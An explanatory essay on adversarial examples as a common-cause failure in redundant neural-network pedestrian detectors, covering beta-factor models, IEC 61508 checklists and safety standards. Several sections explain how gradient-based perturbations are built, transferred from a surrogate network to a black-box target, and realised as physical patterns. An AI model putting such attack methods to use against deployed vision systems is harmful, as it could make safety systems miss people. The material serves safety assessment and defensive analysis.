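# Adversarial example transfer as a common-cause failure in redundant neural networks

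## Redundant channels, common-cause failure and adversarial examples

In safety engineering, redundancy means providing more than one way to perform a function, so that the function survives when one way fails. Cars have two brake circuits for this reason, and oil platforms have several gas detectors in one area. A *channel* is a complete path that can perform the safety function alone. Extra channels help against failures that affect one channel at a time, but much less against a *common-cause failure*, in which one shared cause disables two or more channels. A standard remedy is to make the channels different from one another.

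An image altered slightly to make one neural network misread it is often also misread by a second network with a different design. Using different networks in two redundant channels may therefore provide less protection against common-cause failure than the difference in design suggests.

### Two pedestrian detectors

A car with automatic emergency braking might have two cameras covering the road ahead, each feeding its own neural network, which reports whether the image contains a pedestrian. Each camera with its network is a channel. The car brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian. Engineers call this one-out-of-two (1oo2) voting, because one vote is enough to trigger the safe action. The car fails to brake only when both channels miss the same person. However, a false detection in either channel also stops the car, so the pair brakes unnecessarily up to twice as often as one channel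 would.

Two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) adds a third detector and brakes when at least two of the three detect an obstacle. A phantom detection by one detector no longer stops the car, and a miss by one detector does not prevent braking. The car fails to brake if any two detectors miss the obstacle, and there are three such pairs. Safety engineers call a miss a dangerous failure and needless braking a safe failure, even though needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The calculations below count misses.

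Suppose each detector misses the pedestrian once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the car needs to brake for somebody. If the two detectors fail independently, the chance that both miss is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Adding the second detector cuts misses a thousandfold without improving either detector. Independence also reduces the testing needed, because a team can test each detector separately and multiply the results. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a system misses no more than once in a million demands, a team needs about three million demands in a row without a miss. Showing that one detector misses no more than once in 1,000 takes about three thousand.

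This result depends entirely on independence. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the general rule that the probability of both items failing is the probability that one fails times the probability that the other fails given that the first has. This reduces to multiplying the two detectors' individual miss probabilities only when a miss by one does not change the probability of a miss by the other.

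The usual way to account for the rest is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each channel's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. The *beta factor* β is the fraction of a single channel's failures that also disable the other channels. If one detector misses 1,000 times in a million demands and β is 2%, the other detector also misses on 20 of those demands because of a shared cause. The remaining 980 misses are independent, and about one of them coincides with an independent miss by the other detector. The pair therefore fails about 21 times in a million demands, and about 20 of those failures have a shared cause.

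A β of 2% looks too low, even allowing for the uncertainty in field estimates. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They proposed β values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's own handbook. For fire and gas detectors they proposed 15%. These values rest partly on judgement. The team counted simultaneous failures of similar equipment even where the items served different safety functions, and its estimates for shutdown valves ranged from 5% on one installation to 40% on another. The table shows failures to brake per million demands when each detector alone misses once in 1,000.

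| Arrangement | No shared failures | β = 2% | β = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two detectors, one vote brakes (1oo2) | 1 | 21 | 151 |
| Three detectors, two votes brake (2oo3) | 3 | 23 | 152 |
| Three detectors, one vote brakes (1oo3) | 0.001 | 20 | 150 |

Adding a third detector that can trigger the brake alone cuts independent misses by another factor of a thousand but hardly reduces the total, because most of the remaining misses are shared. Shared misses also limit the benefit of better detectors. If each detector in the original pair missed a tenth as often, independent misses would fall a hundredfold but shared misses only tenfold.

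The near-equality of 1oo2 and 2oo3 in the last two columns comes from the model itself. For standby equipment that technicians test at intervals of length τ, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure on demand as

- 1oo2: $\dfrac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \dfrac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$
- 2oo3: $[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2 + \dfrac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$

where λ is now the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test. The second term is the shared one. A shared failure lies hidden for half the test interval on average, hence the 2, and the voting makes no difference to it because the model assumes that a common cause takes out every channel. Real causes are less thorough. Among the 346 level transmitters that Hauge and colleagues reviewed, three common-cause events disabled nine, two and two devices. For a pair of channels the assumption costs nothing;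 for larger groups it is pessimistic.

### Root causes, coupling factors and diversity

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that after some five decades of work there is still no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, counts only events in which two or more separate channels fail concurrently and the whole system fails as a result. That wording dates from the 2010 edition. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, adds definitions for classes of AI software. Other definitions of common-cause failure are looser, but they all involve two or more channels failing from one shared cause. Most of them exclude cascading failures, in which one channel's failure damages the next.

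A common-cause failure requires a *root cause* and a *coupling factor*. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure, the one that would have to be corrected to prevent it from happening again. The coupling factor is a property shared by several channels that lets one cause affect them all.

Hauge and colleagues illustrate this with transmitters that measure the liquid level in a single vessel. If one operator calibrates all of them and makes a systematic error, they all read wrong together, and a safety system that compares their readings does not detect the error. The calibration error is the root cause, and the coupling factor is the shared operator, together with the similarity of the devices. The coupling factor does not cause a failure by itself, since a careful operator can calibrate all the transmitters for years without harm. Moisture can similarly cause a row of flame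 detectors to fail together if they are all exposed to sea spray, in which case the coupling factor is their shared location.

An engineer can remove a root cause, for instance by training the operator or sealing a junction box, or weaken the coupling, for instance by moving the devices apart. *Diversity*, which means performing the same function by different means, also weakens the coupling. An example is measuring the level with two different physical principles. Hauge and colleagues warn that diversity can itself introduce human error, because technicians get less practice on each kind of device when a plant has more kinds. For automated vehicles, *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) recommends varying the sensors, the software or the control method. The designer of the two-detector car might buy networks of different architecture from different suppliers.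 An assessor who accepts that the channels differ then allows a lower estimate of joint failure, called a *diversity credit*. For hardware, this credit comes from a scored checklist.

The distinction between random and systematic failures also matters for neural networks. A *random failure* happens at an unpredictable time, but its rate may be predictable, which permits probability calculations, according to the "Random Failure" entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary. Corrosion and fatigue cause random failures. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in specification, design, installation, operation or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the conditions that expose the mistake recur.

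A network's misses are systematic failures, because nothing in the network wears out and the same picture produces the same wrong answer every time. The rate of one miss in 1,000 demands therefore depends on the mix of pictures encountered on the road. Two copies of one network that receive the same picture miss the same pedestrians, so for those misses β is 100% and the second copy protects only against broken hardware. Any protection against misreading has to come from differences between the networks or between their pictures.

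### What a network learns, and how an attacker uses it

A classifier is a program that predicts which of a fixed set of categories an input belongs to. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one brightness value from 0 to 255 for each colour of each pixel, so a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. A neural network turns that list into a score for each category through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. Engineers set the weights, which often number in the millions, by training. They feed in a labelled picture and compute the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. Then they calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and move the weight a little in that direction. They repeat this over a very large number of labelled pictures. A pedestrian detector scores many regions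 of each picture in much the same way and also reports where the person is.

Training strengthens whatever patterns in the pixel values help to separate the labels. Nobody specifies that pedestrians have legs. Some of the patterns match shapes that a person would recognise, while others are textures or faint regularities that a person would never notice. The trained network divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one per category, and the borders between regions can pass very close to ordinary photographs.

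An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, write it as $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, where x is the original picture and δ is the change. The attacker looks for the δ that changes the output most, subject to $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest change the analyst assumes the attacker can make.

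The search uses the same kind of gradient calculation as training, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and works out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker then moves each value slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. Each change is tiny, but about 150,000 of them all act to increase the loss. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a network identifies a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. One such step, which changes no pixel value by more than 4/255 of the brightness range, makes the network choose a wrong category, and a person cannot see the change.

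Researchers usually state attack budgets for images in brightness levels out of 255, and a network that withstands a budget of 4 may fail at 16. This unit hardly applies to the car, because a person at the roadside can change the scene but cannot edit pixel values. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to such attacks from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. A physical attack like these has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Its natural budget is an area of surface, within which the attacker can change the colours without limit.

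### From one network to the next

The search described above requires the network's weights, which a car maker has no reason to publish. An attacker without them can build the adversarial example on another model, the *surrogate*, and then try it on the *target* model. If the example fools the target too, it *transfers*. The *transfer rate*, T, is the share of examples that fool the target among those that fool the surrogate.

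*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first extensive study of transfer with large models and a large dataset. Untargeted examples, which only need to cause some wrong answer, transferred easily between architectures. Targeted examples, which are meant to cause a particular wrong answer, almost never caused that answer in another model unless they were built against several surrogate models at once. Examples built this way also worked against Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose internals the researchers could not inspect. Untargeted transfer is enough to make a pedestrian detector fail, since any answer other than "pedestrian" is a miss.

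The problem persists in newer networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, built adversarial examples on small networks and tested them on larger ones, mostly of other designs, without querying the targets beforehand. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels out of 255, networks with ordinary training classified only 33% of the altered pictures correctly on average. Adversarial examples transfer largely because of similarities that networks develop when trained for the same task, whatever their architecture.

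When such an attacker alters the scene in front of the car, the altered scene is the root cause of failure. The scene is also a coupling factor, however much the two networks differ, because both detectors receive pictures of it. T then resembles β, since each is the fraction of one channel's failures that the other channel shares. But β averages over failures that occur in service, and T over inputs built to cause failure. The *joint attack success*, J, is the share of attempts that make all the channels needed for safety fail on the same input. With invented figures, if an attack fools the first detector 90 times in 100 and half of those examples transfer, J is 45 in 100. The same pair might miss 21 pedestrians in a million on ordinary roads, and neither figure can be derived from the other.

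According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini extended the analysis of redundancy to security in 2004, with an adversary as the common cause of failure. It is less settled which differences between neural networks are useful. In *AdROD* (2026), a defence for the object detectors of automated cars, giving the networks different weights did not sufficiently prevent attacks from transferring between them. Also varying the input transformation lowered attack success by a further 26.3 percentage points on average.

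Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, go further and propose judging a group of models by how differently an attacker has to break them, regardless of how differently they are built. They count the fewest distinct inputs that together defeat a given share of the group. For the two-detector car, the critical count is one, because an attacker needs only a single altered scene that defeats both networks. Diversity claims usually rest on differences in architecture, supplier and training data, which an assessor can easily document, but these differences may not stop an attacker from finding an input that defeats every channel.

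## What hardware common-cause checklists count, and where they leave deliberate attacks

An assessor who needs a β for a new design rarely has enough failure records to estimate it, so the usual tool is a checklist. The best known is Annex D of IEC 61508-6, the part of the standard that gives guidelines and worked examples for applying the requirements in the other parts. IEC marks the annex as informative, so designers need not follow it, and its title restricts it to hardware-related common-cause failures.

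In 1987 R. A. Humphreys published a scheme in which experts weighted eight factors to estimate β at between 0.01% and 30%, according to Hauge and colleagues. The British firm AEA Technology refined the scheme in 1996, and IEC adapted the result for its standard. The current edition, from 2010, has 37 questions, according to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024). The row scores below come from IEC's 1997 draft, which has 39 rows, so individual scores may differ from the current ones. The eight categories and the two ends of the β scale are the same in both versions.

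The final vote on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. The new Part 6 adds ways to estimate β for redundant devices on one circuit board and for complex chips. The title of Annex D still contained "hardware-related" in the draft that IEC (2025) sent out for comment and voting.

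### From yes-or-no answers to a beta factor

The questions fall into eight categories: separation; diversity and redundancy; complexity, design and experience; assessment and feedback; procedures; competence and training; environmental control; and environmental testing. The assessor answers each question yes or no, and each yes earns points in one or both of two columns, X and Y. Sensors and actuators have one pair of columns, and the logic system, the electronics that decides whether to act, has another.

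The checklist has two columns because many common-cause failures do not strike all channels at the same moment. IEC's example is a broken cooling fan. The channels warm up at different rates and tolerate different amounts of heat, so the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. A self-test that runs every minute finds the first failure and shuts the machine down in time. Column X holds the points for features that such tests make more valuable, mainly those that separate the channels or make them different. Column Y holds the points that testing does not affect. Separate circuit boards, for instance, earn 3 points in X and 1 in Y.

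A factor Z, between 0 and 2, measures how good the self-tests are. For a logic system, Z is 2 if the tests find at least 99% of faults and repeat within a minute, and 0 if they repeat less often than every five minutes. For sensors and actuators, a test interval under two hours is enough for the top value. Z counts only if the system also reacts to what the tests find, for example by shutting down before a second channel can fail, so it doesn't count for a process plant that keeps running after a detected fault.

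The assessor then works out two scores:

- $S = X + Y$, for failures that the self-tests cannot find
- $S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y$, for failures that they can find

Each score leads to a β through the same table.

| Score | β for a logic system | β for sensors or actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

The rate of dangerous common-cause failures is $\lambda_{DU}\beta + \lambda_{DD}\beta_D$, where λ_DU is one channel's rate of dangerous failures that the tests don't detect, λ_DD is its rate of dangerous failures that they do detect, and β_D is the value of β for S_D.

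IEC works through four logic systems, two with diverse channels and two with channels of the same technology. In each pair, one system has good self-tests and the other has poor ones. All four get half the available points in every category except diversity.

| System | X | Y | S | β | Z | S_D | β_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, good tests | 33.5 | 25.5 | 59 | 2% | 2 | 126 | 0.5% |
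| Diverse, poor tests | 33.5 | 25.5 | 59 | 2% | 0 | 59 | 2% |
| Same technology, good tests | 21 | 23.5 | 44.5 | 5% | 2 | 86.5 | 1% |
| Same technology, poor tests | 21 | 23.5 | 44.5 | 5% | 0 | 44.5 | 5% |

The 1997 draft lists β for the two same-technology systems as 2% instead of 5%. This must be an error, because their score of 44.5 is in the lowest band and the draft's β_D line lists 5% for the same score.

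With self-tests that find 99% of dangerous failures, about 0.5% of one channel's dangerous failures also disable the other channel in the diverse system, compared with about 1% in the same-technology system. The diverse system's figure combines a β of 0.5% for the failures the tests find with a β of 2% for the 1% they miss. The diversity credit in this example is therefore a factor of two with good tests and two and a half without them.

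Diversity accounts for 14.5 points of the difference in S. The example does not itemise them, but the diverse system's score equals the sum for five answers: one electronic channel and one built from relays (7 points), hardware self-tests that use a different technology (4.5), separate maintenance (2.5), designers who did not communicate (2), and separate commissioning tests and testers (1.5). Nearly half of the diversity score therefore comes from pairing a computer with relays. The credit also depends on where the bands lie. Half a point more in any category would lift the same-technology system to 45, where its β would also be 2%, so in the versions with poor tests diversity would not lower β. Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist because an engineer usually has to improve several answers before β changes, and better separation alone may not change it.

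### Scoring two neural networks

An assessor can apply the same procedure to the two-detector car from the previous section. The detectors count as part of the logic system and not in the sensor columns, because IEC has assessors score sensors this way if they contain programmable electronics and sit in the same building or vehicle as the logic system's main unit. Suppose that the two networks come from different suppliers and run on separate boards in one housing, and that the car maker is conscientious. The table gives a plausible set of yes answers, with their X and Y points in brackets.

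| Category | Questions answered yes | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Separate signal cables (1.5, 1.5); separate boards (3, 1) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | Hardware self-tests of the same technology (2, 1); different designers (1, 1); separate commissioning tests and testers (1, 0.5) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Complexity, design, experience | Channels exchange only votes and test data (0.5, 0.5); ten or fewer inputs or outputs (0, 1); over-voltage protection (1.5, 0.5); parts rated with a margin (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
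| Assessment and feedback | Failure analysis (0, 3); design reviews (0, 3); analysis of field failures (0.5, 3.5) | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Procedures | Written system for tracing causes (0, 1.5); no relocation of parts (0.5, 0.5); repair at a qualified centre (0.5, 1); self-tests that find 90% to 99% of faults (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Competence and training | Designers trained in common-cause failure (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
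| Environmental control | Limited access (0.5, 2.5); operation within the tested range (3, 1); signal cables apart from power cables (2, 1) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Environmental testing | Tested for immunity to heat, vibration, interference and so on (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 33 | 38 |

S is 71, which gives a β of 1%. If the self-tests run every few seconds, Z is 1.5, S_D is 120.5 and β_D is 0.5%, the lowest value on the scale.

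Little of this score depends on the networks, whose architecture, training data and weights earn no points of their own. Buying them from two suppliers earns 2 points for separate designers and perhaps 1.5 for separate commissioning. The rows worth more points don't apply because both networks run on programmable electronics. The simplicity row earns a point because a channel with one camera cable and one output has far fewer than ten inputs and outputs, even though each image sent through the cable contains about 150,000 numbers.

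If the car maker saves money by installing two copies of one network, the 3.5 points for separate designers and testers disappear, S falls to 67.5, and β rises to 2%. That may be reasonable for broken boards, but identical networks misread the same pictures, so their β for misreadings is 100%, fifty times higher. For the two different networks, if each misses once in 1,000 demands, a β of 1% predicts about 11 joint misses per million demands, and no item on the checklist helps determine whether that prediction is close.

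For a single safety system that rarely has to act, the best result IEC lets anyone claim is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands. Eleven in a million is just short of that, so an assessor who applied the checklist's β to misreadings would get a figure that looks both excellent and permissible.

If the two cameras and their processors counted as sensors instead, differences between them would earn more points. Devices from different manufacturers, or with different electrical designs, get 5.5 points, and devices that rely on different physical principles get 7.5. But two cameras of different makes receive light from the same scene.

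### Limits that IEC sets on its own method

Using the annex this way would break one of its instructions. IEC warns assessors not to assume that the method yields an overall failure rate that includes software failures. One reason is that the beta-factor model derives the rate of common-cause failures from the rate of random hardware failures, which contains no information about software complexity. IEC also considered it impracticable to model systematic failures, which include a network's misreadings.

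The standard covers software separately, through requirements on how engineers specify, write and test it, and this process doesn't produce a number. In the draft of the new Part 1, IEC accepts that in general nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failures, but lets a developer treat the numerical safety target as achieved if the project has met every requirement. Two networks developed this way could therefore count as meeting the target without anyone having estimated how often they fail together.

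Whether a network can pass through it depends on the network's software technology class, which reflects how far engineers can apply existing safety methods to AI software. The same draft covers class I, and class II if the developer also meets the extra requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III, but it does allow assessors to apply safety integrity levels, IEC's four grades of reliability, to hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. The boards in the car could therefore get a good β and a formal grade even if the networks on them fell outside the standard.

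The figures are uncertain even for hardware. IEC knew of no data on hardware common-cause failures to calibrate the tables against, and based them on engineering judgement. It called the justification for tying common-cause failures to random ones tenuous, though it reported that the two do go together in practice. One plausible reason is that equipment that breaks often needs more repairs, and each repair gives a technician a chance to introduce the same mistake into several channels. IEC also deliberately set the top of the β scale lower than usual, because it assumed that designers follow the rest of the standard and so have fewer systematic failures.

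Two later assessments of the scale disagree. Govardhan Rao (2026) argues in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that the method often gives estimates that are too high, which leads designers to add needless complexity and cost. Hauge and colleagues suspect that the 10% maximum for sensors is too low for some facilities, and the 15% they proposed for fire and gas detectors exceeds it. Their view has more evidence behind it, drawn from thousands of maintenance records, although those records cover only oil and gas. Govardhan Rao also considers the eight categories too generic to suit every industry. In the railway events behind that judgement, most common-cause failures arose in operation, whereas the checklist focuses more on design.

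### How an attacker would change the answers

If an attacker tries to hide a pedestrian from the car by pasting a printed pattern where both cameras can see it, most of the answers in the table stay the same. The two channels still have separate cables and boards, and their designers still have not met. These facts make it less likely that one spilled drink or wiring mistake disables both channels, but they have no effect on a pattern that reaches both channels through their cameras.

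The X column is the least applicable to deliberate attacks. Good self-tests make its points worth more because a shared cause usually takes time to reach the second channel, which lets the tests catch the first failure. An altered scene reaches both networks within a fraction of a second. The self-tests also find nothing, because the processors, memory and cables work correctly while the networks misread the picture. For this cause, Z should be 0 and S_D should be no higher than S.

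An assessor could account for deliberate attacks in a few rows of the checklist. In the failure analysis row, a team that lists an altered scene as a source of common-cause failure has to show that the design eliminates it. If the team can't, the answer is no and the system loses 3 points. Another row covers whether the system operates within the range of temperature, dust, vibration "and so on" over which the manufacturer tested it. An assessor who read "and so on" broadly might decide that adversarial images fall outside that range, and the system would lose 4 points.

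The idea behind the environmental testing row is close to what an assessor would need. An electromagnetic immunity test exposes equipment to interference of a stated strength and checks that it still works. A test with adversarial examples does the same with a stated perturbation budget. The row carries 20 points, more than any other, but the influences it lists are physical, such as shock and humidity, and the tests have to reach levels found in recognised standards.

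The row on experience in similar environments is a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Five years without trouble is good evidence about corrosion, which proceeds at much the same pace every year, but attackers may not have tried yet.

The row on access is the closest to security. It gives 0.5 points in X and 2.5 in Y if the assessor confirms that personnel access is limited, for example by locked cabinets or an inaccessible position. In the car, S would be 68 without these points, and β would double to 2%. A locked housing helps against an intruder who wants to cut a cable, replace the software or copy a network's weights, but not against an attacker at the roadside. Having the weights would help that attacker, but they are not necessary when adversarial examples built on a surrogate network often transfer.

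A very strict assessor could answer no to all four of these rows (failure analysis, tested range, environmental testing and access). The car would then lose 30 points and end with S at 41 and a β of 5%, the maximum on the scale for logic systems. If half of the attacks that fool one detector also fool the other, the corresponding fraction is 50%, ten times that maximum. Adding a question about attackers would not solve this, because the scale would need a higher maximum, and a hardware failure rate would still be the wrong quantity to multiply by the result.

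### Other checklists

The machinery industry uses shorter lists. IEC 62061, its standard for safety control systems, has a simplified version of the IEC 61508 checklist. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, replaces the sliding scale with a pass mark. In its 2015 edition, a design needs 65 points out of 100 to pass. Separation is worth up to 15 points, diversity 20 and resistance to environmental influences 35, so a design with no diversity can pass with 80. The standard's simplified calculation then assumes a β of 2% for every design that passes, so adding diversity to a design that already passes does not lower the assumed β.

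BETAPLUS, a method that the reliability engineer David J. Smith describes in his handbooks, has much the same categories as IEC 61508 but calibrates its scores against field data. This addresses the complaint that IEC's numbers rest on judgement, but it does not help with attacks, because the field data cover equipment failures in ordinary service.

In 2024, Govardhan Rao and colleagues proposed adding 33 questions to IEC's 37 and replacing the scoring. They could not extend the old scoring because IEC has not explained how it chose the points for each question. The new scheme groups the questions under ten defences. A defence scores 1 if every answer is yes, 5 if at least half are, and 10 otherwise, so a lower total gives a lower β. To find β, the total is divided by its maximum of 100 and multiplied by a starting β of 10%, 20% or 30%, which depends on the strength of the company's safety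 culture. In their example, a system that protects a pipeline against overpressure has two defences that score 10, seven that score 5 and one that scores 1, for a total of 56. A strong safety culture gives a starting β of 10%, so the system's β is 5.6%.

The possible values of β run from 1% to 30%, so this scale at least allows a high result. One question, whether the channels run different, separately developed software, applies directly to the two networks. But a single yes changes β only if it lifts the whole diversity defence from one level to the next. Moving that defence from weak to medium would lower β by half a percentage point in a company with a strong safety culture. The checklist keeps the row on locked cabinets and adds a question on external causes such as fire, vehicle impact and lightning. None of the 70 questions mentions an attacker, although Govardhan Rao and colleagues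 give artificial intelligence as a reason for making the list extensible.

### Malice in the safety standards

IEC 61508 does address malice, though outside the checklist. O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, an excerpt from a handbook on safety-critical systems, lists malevolent and unauthorised actions among that year's changes. Clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 1 requires the team that analyses hazards to consider all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, expressly including malevolent or unauthorised action. If the team finds a reasonably foreseeable security threat of this kind, it should carry out a security threats analysis. A later clause recommends a vulnerability analysis, from which the team can derive security requirements.

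In the third edition of the standard, IEC (2026) again limits its binding requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis. For everything after that, it refers engineers to the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, along with IEC TR 63069, a technical report on coordinating safety with security. The 2025 draft expressly excluded the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from harming a safety system, but in a firmer passage IEC also called it essential to take protective measures in all relevant phases once a security assessment has found a foreseeable risk. The draft's exclusion concerned malevolent action arising from a "cybersecurity" risk, while the third edition uses only "security". This small change matters for the car because a pattern on a wall was arguably never a cybersecurity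 risk, but it fits easily under the broader word.

Related standards also address security separately. O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* reports that the 2016 revision of the process-industry standard added a clause on security vulnerabilities. For machinery, IEC refers readers of IEC 62061 to a separate report, IEC TR 63074, for specific security measures.

A participant in the standards work predicted that many people would dislike the treatment of cybersecurity in an early draft of the third edition, because it was "essentially completely left out" (*IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers). This criticism is too harsh for the edition as it now stands, which still requires the hazard analysis to consider malice, but it accurately describes the annex on common-cause failure.

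It makes sense to cover hardware failures and deliberate attacks in separate documents. A failure rate is an average over many similar events, which an attacker who studies the system and picks the moment does not produce. Security specialists also know more about intruders than reliability engineers do. Separate documents can be updated at different speeds, which matters because attack methods change every year and IEC 61508 has gone sixteen years between editions.

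### The same division in nuclear plants and cars

US nuclear regulation has a similar limit. Branch Technical Position 7-19, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its reviewers on common-cause failure in digital safety systems, deals with latent design defects, meaning mistakes that designers made without noticing. The method differs from Annex D in that applicants do not calculate a β for software. They assume that the common-cause failure happens during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and show that other, diverse equipment would cope. This analysis would hold for any cause of the joint failure, including a deliberate attack, provided that the same cause could not also disable the diverse equipment.

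The 2011 revision of the Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.152 comes closer to addressing security. It covers secure environments for developing and operating safety computers, to prevent undocumented changes and accidental interference from connected systems. Deliberate cyberattacks fall under a different regulation, which has its own guide. Internationally, IEC 62859 sets requirements for coordinating safety and cybersecurity in nuclear control systems, chiefly so that measures taken for one do not undermine the other.

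For cars, ISO 26262-9 covers the analysis of dependent failures, in which engineers look for root causes and coupling factors that could defeat two supposedly independent elements. They must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they do not have to give a β. ISO 26262 concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and a network that computes exactly what its weights prescribe has not malfunctioned in that sense. ISO 21448 closes much of this gap by covering hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough. It leaves attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, under which a team identifies what an attacker might damage, traces the paths of attack, and rates each for feasibility and for impact on safety, money, operation and privacy.

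### An altered scene between the two analyses

In the case of the printed pattern, a thorough hazard team records that someone might alter the scene so that both detectors miss a pedestrian. Under IEC 61508 or the car standards, the entry then goes to the security team.

Much of that team's work is finding ways into the car's networks, update service and diagnostic port, and working out who could use each one and how to keep them out. The pattern needs none of these routes, because the camera is supposed to accept whatever light reaches it. There is no login to protect, forged message to detect or altered file to find, so the usual security measures do not apply.

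A good security team would still list the pattern as a threat, which ISO/SAE 21434 allows. The team would rate the impact as severe and the feasibility of the attack perhaps as high, since a surrogate network is easy to obtain. It would then look for something that lowers the risk, and the obvious candidate is the second detector. Whether the second detector lowers the risk depends on J, the share of attempts that defeat both channels at once. Neither the feasibility and impact ratings nor any step in Annex D requires the team to measure J.

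The safety and security teams could each rely on the other. The security file might list redundancy as the protection against altered scenes and cite the safety file as evidence that the channels are independent. The safety file would contain a β of 1%, obtained from cables, boards, locked housings and separate designers, and a note that the security team handles malicious acts. Both files would comply with their standards. Those standards allow the teams to build adversarial examples against one detector and try them on the other, but neither team is responsible for this unless somebody assigns it.

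## Why an input built against one network fools another

An attack transfers if the target's loss responds to each pixel in much the same way as the surrogate's loss. The *loss gradient* gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small change δ to the picture, the target's loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in each value times the target's gradient for that value. This first-order approximation ignores any curvature in the loss near the picture.

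The attacker has to choose δ from the surrogate's gradient. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what follows when the attacker may move the picture a distance ε, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Under the approximation, the best move is straight along the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss rises by

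$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, \|g\| \cos\theta$$

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. An attacker who holds the target's weights can follow the target's own gradient, which makes cos θ equal to 1. The cosine is therefore the share of a direct attack's effect that carries over from the surrogate. If it is zero, the attack has no first-order effect on the target, however badly it damages the surrogate.

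Demontis and colleagues derive three factors that govern transfer:

- The size of the target's input gradients, ‖g‖. A target with large gradients reacts strongly to small changes, whichever surrogate the attacker used.
- Gradient alignment, cos θ.
- The variance of the surrogate's loss landscape, meaning how much the loss at the attack point would change if the attacker had trained the surrogate on a different sample of the same kind of data. High variance suggests that the attack exploits a quirk of one training run, which the target probably lacks.

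One study tested how attacks transfer between six types of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks, using images of handwritten 8s and 9s and Android apps, some of them malware. On the digits, attacks transferred more between models whose gradients were better aligned. Among models of one type, simpler versions had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Attacks built against simpler models also transferred better on average, even when those models were trained on a fifth of the data.

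Gradient size and variance are comparable only between models of the same type. On the digits, one logistic classifier had the largest gradients without being the most vulnerable. Alignment can be compared across types, but it measures only the share of the effect that transfers. The formula also does not explain the main puzzle, which is why two separately trained networks should have aligned gradients.

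### A worked example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose two linear models each take 1,000 numbers, multiply each number by a weight of +1 or −1, and add the results. A score above zero means "pedestrian". The models' weights have the same sign on 550 inputs and opposite signs on the other 450. One picture scores 1.5 on both models, so each model will miss the pedestrian if its score drops by 1.5 or more.

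The gradient of a linear model's score is its list of weights. These two models' weights agree on 550 of the 1,000 inputs and disagree on 450, so the cosine between their gradients is (550 − 450)/1,000, or 0.1. Two models with weights chosen by coin toss would agree on about 500 inputs and have a cosine near zero, so these two are only slightly more alike than a random pair.

The attacker knows the first model and changes each of the 1,000 inputs by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers that model's score. The score falls by 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, from 1.5 to −18.5. In the second model, 550 of the same changes lower the score and 450 raise it, so the score falls by 100 × 0.02 = 2, from 1.5 to −0.5. Both models therefore miss the pedestrian.

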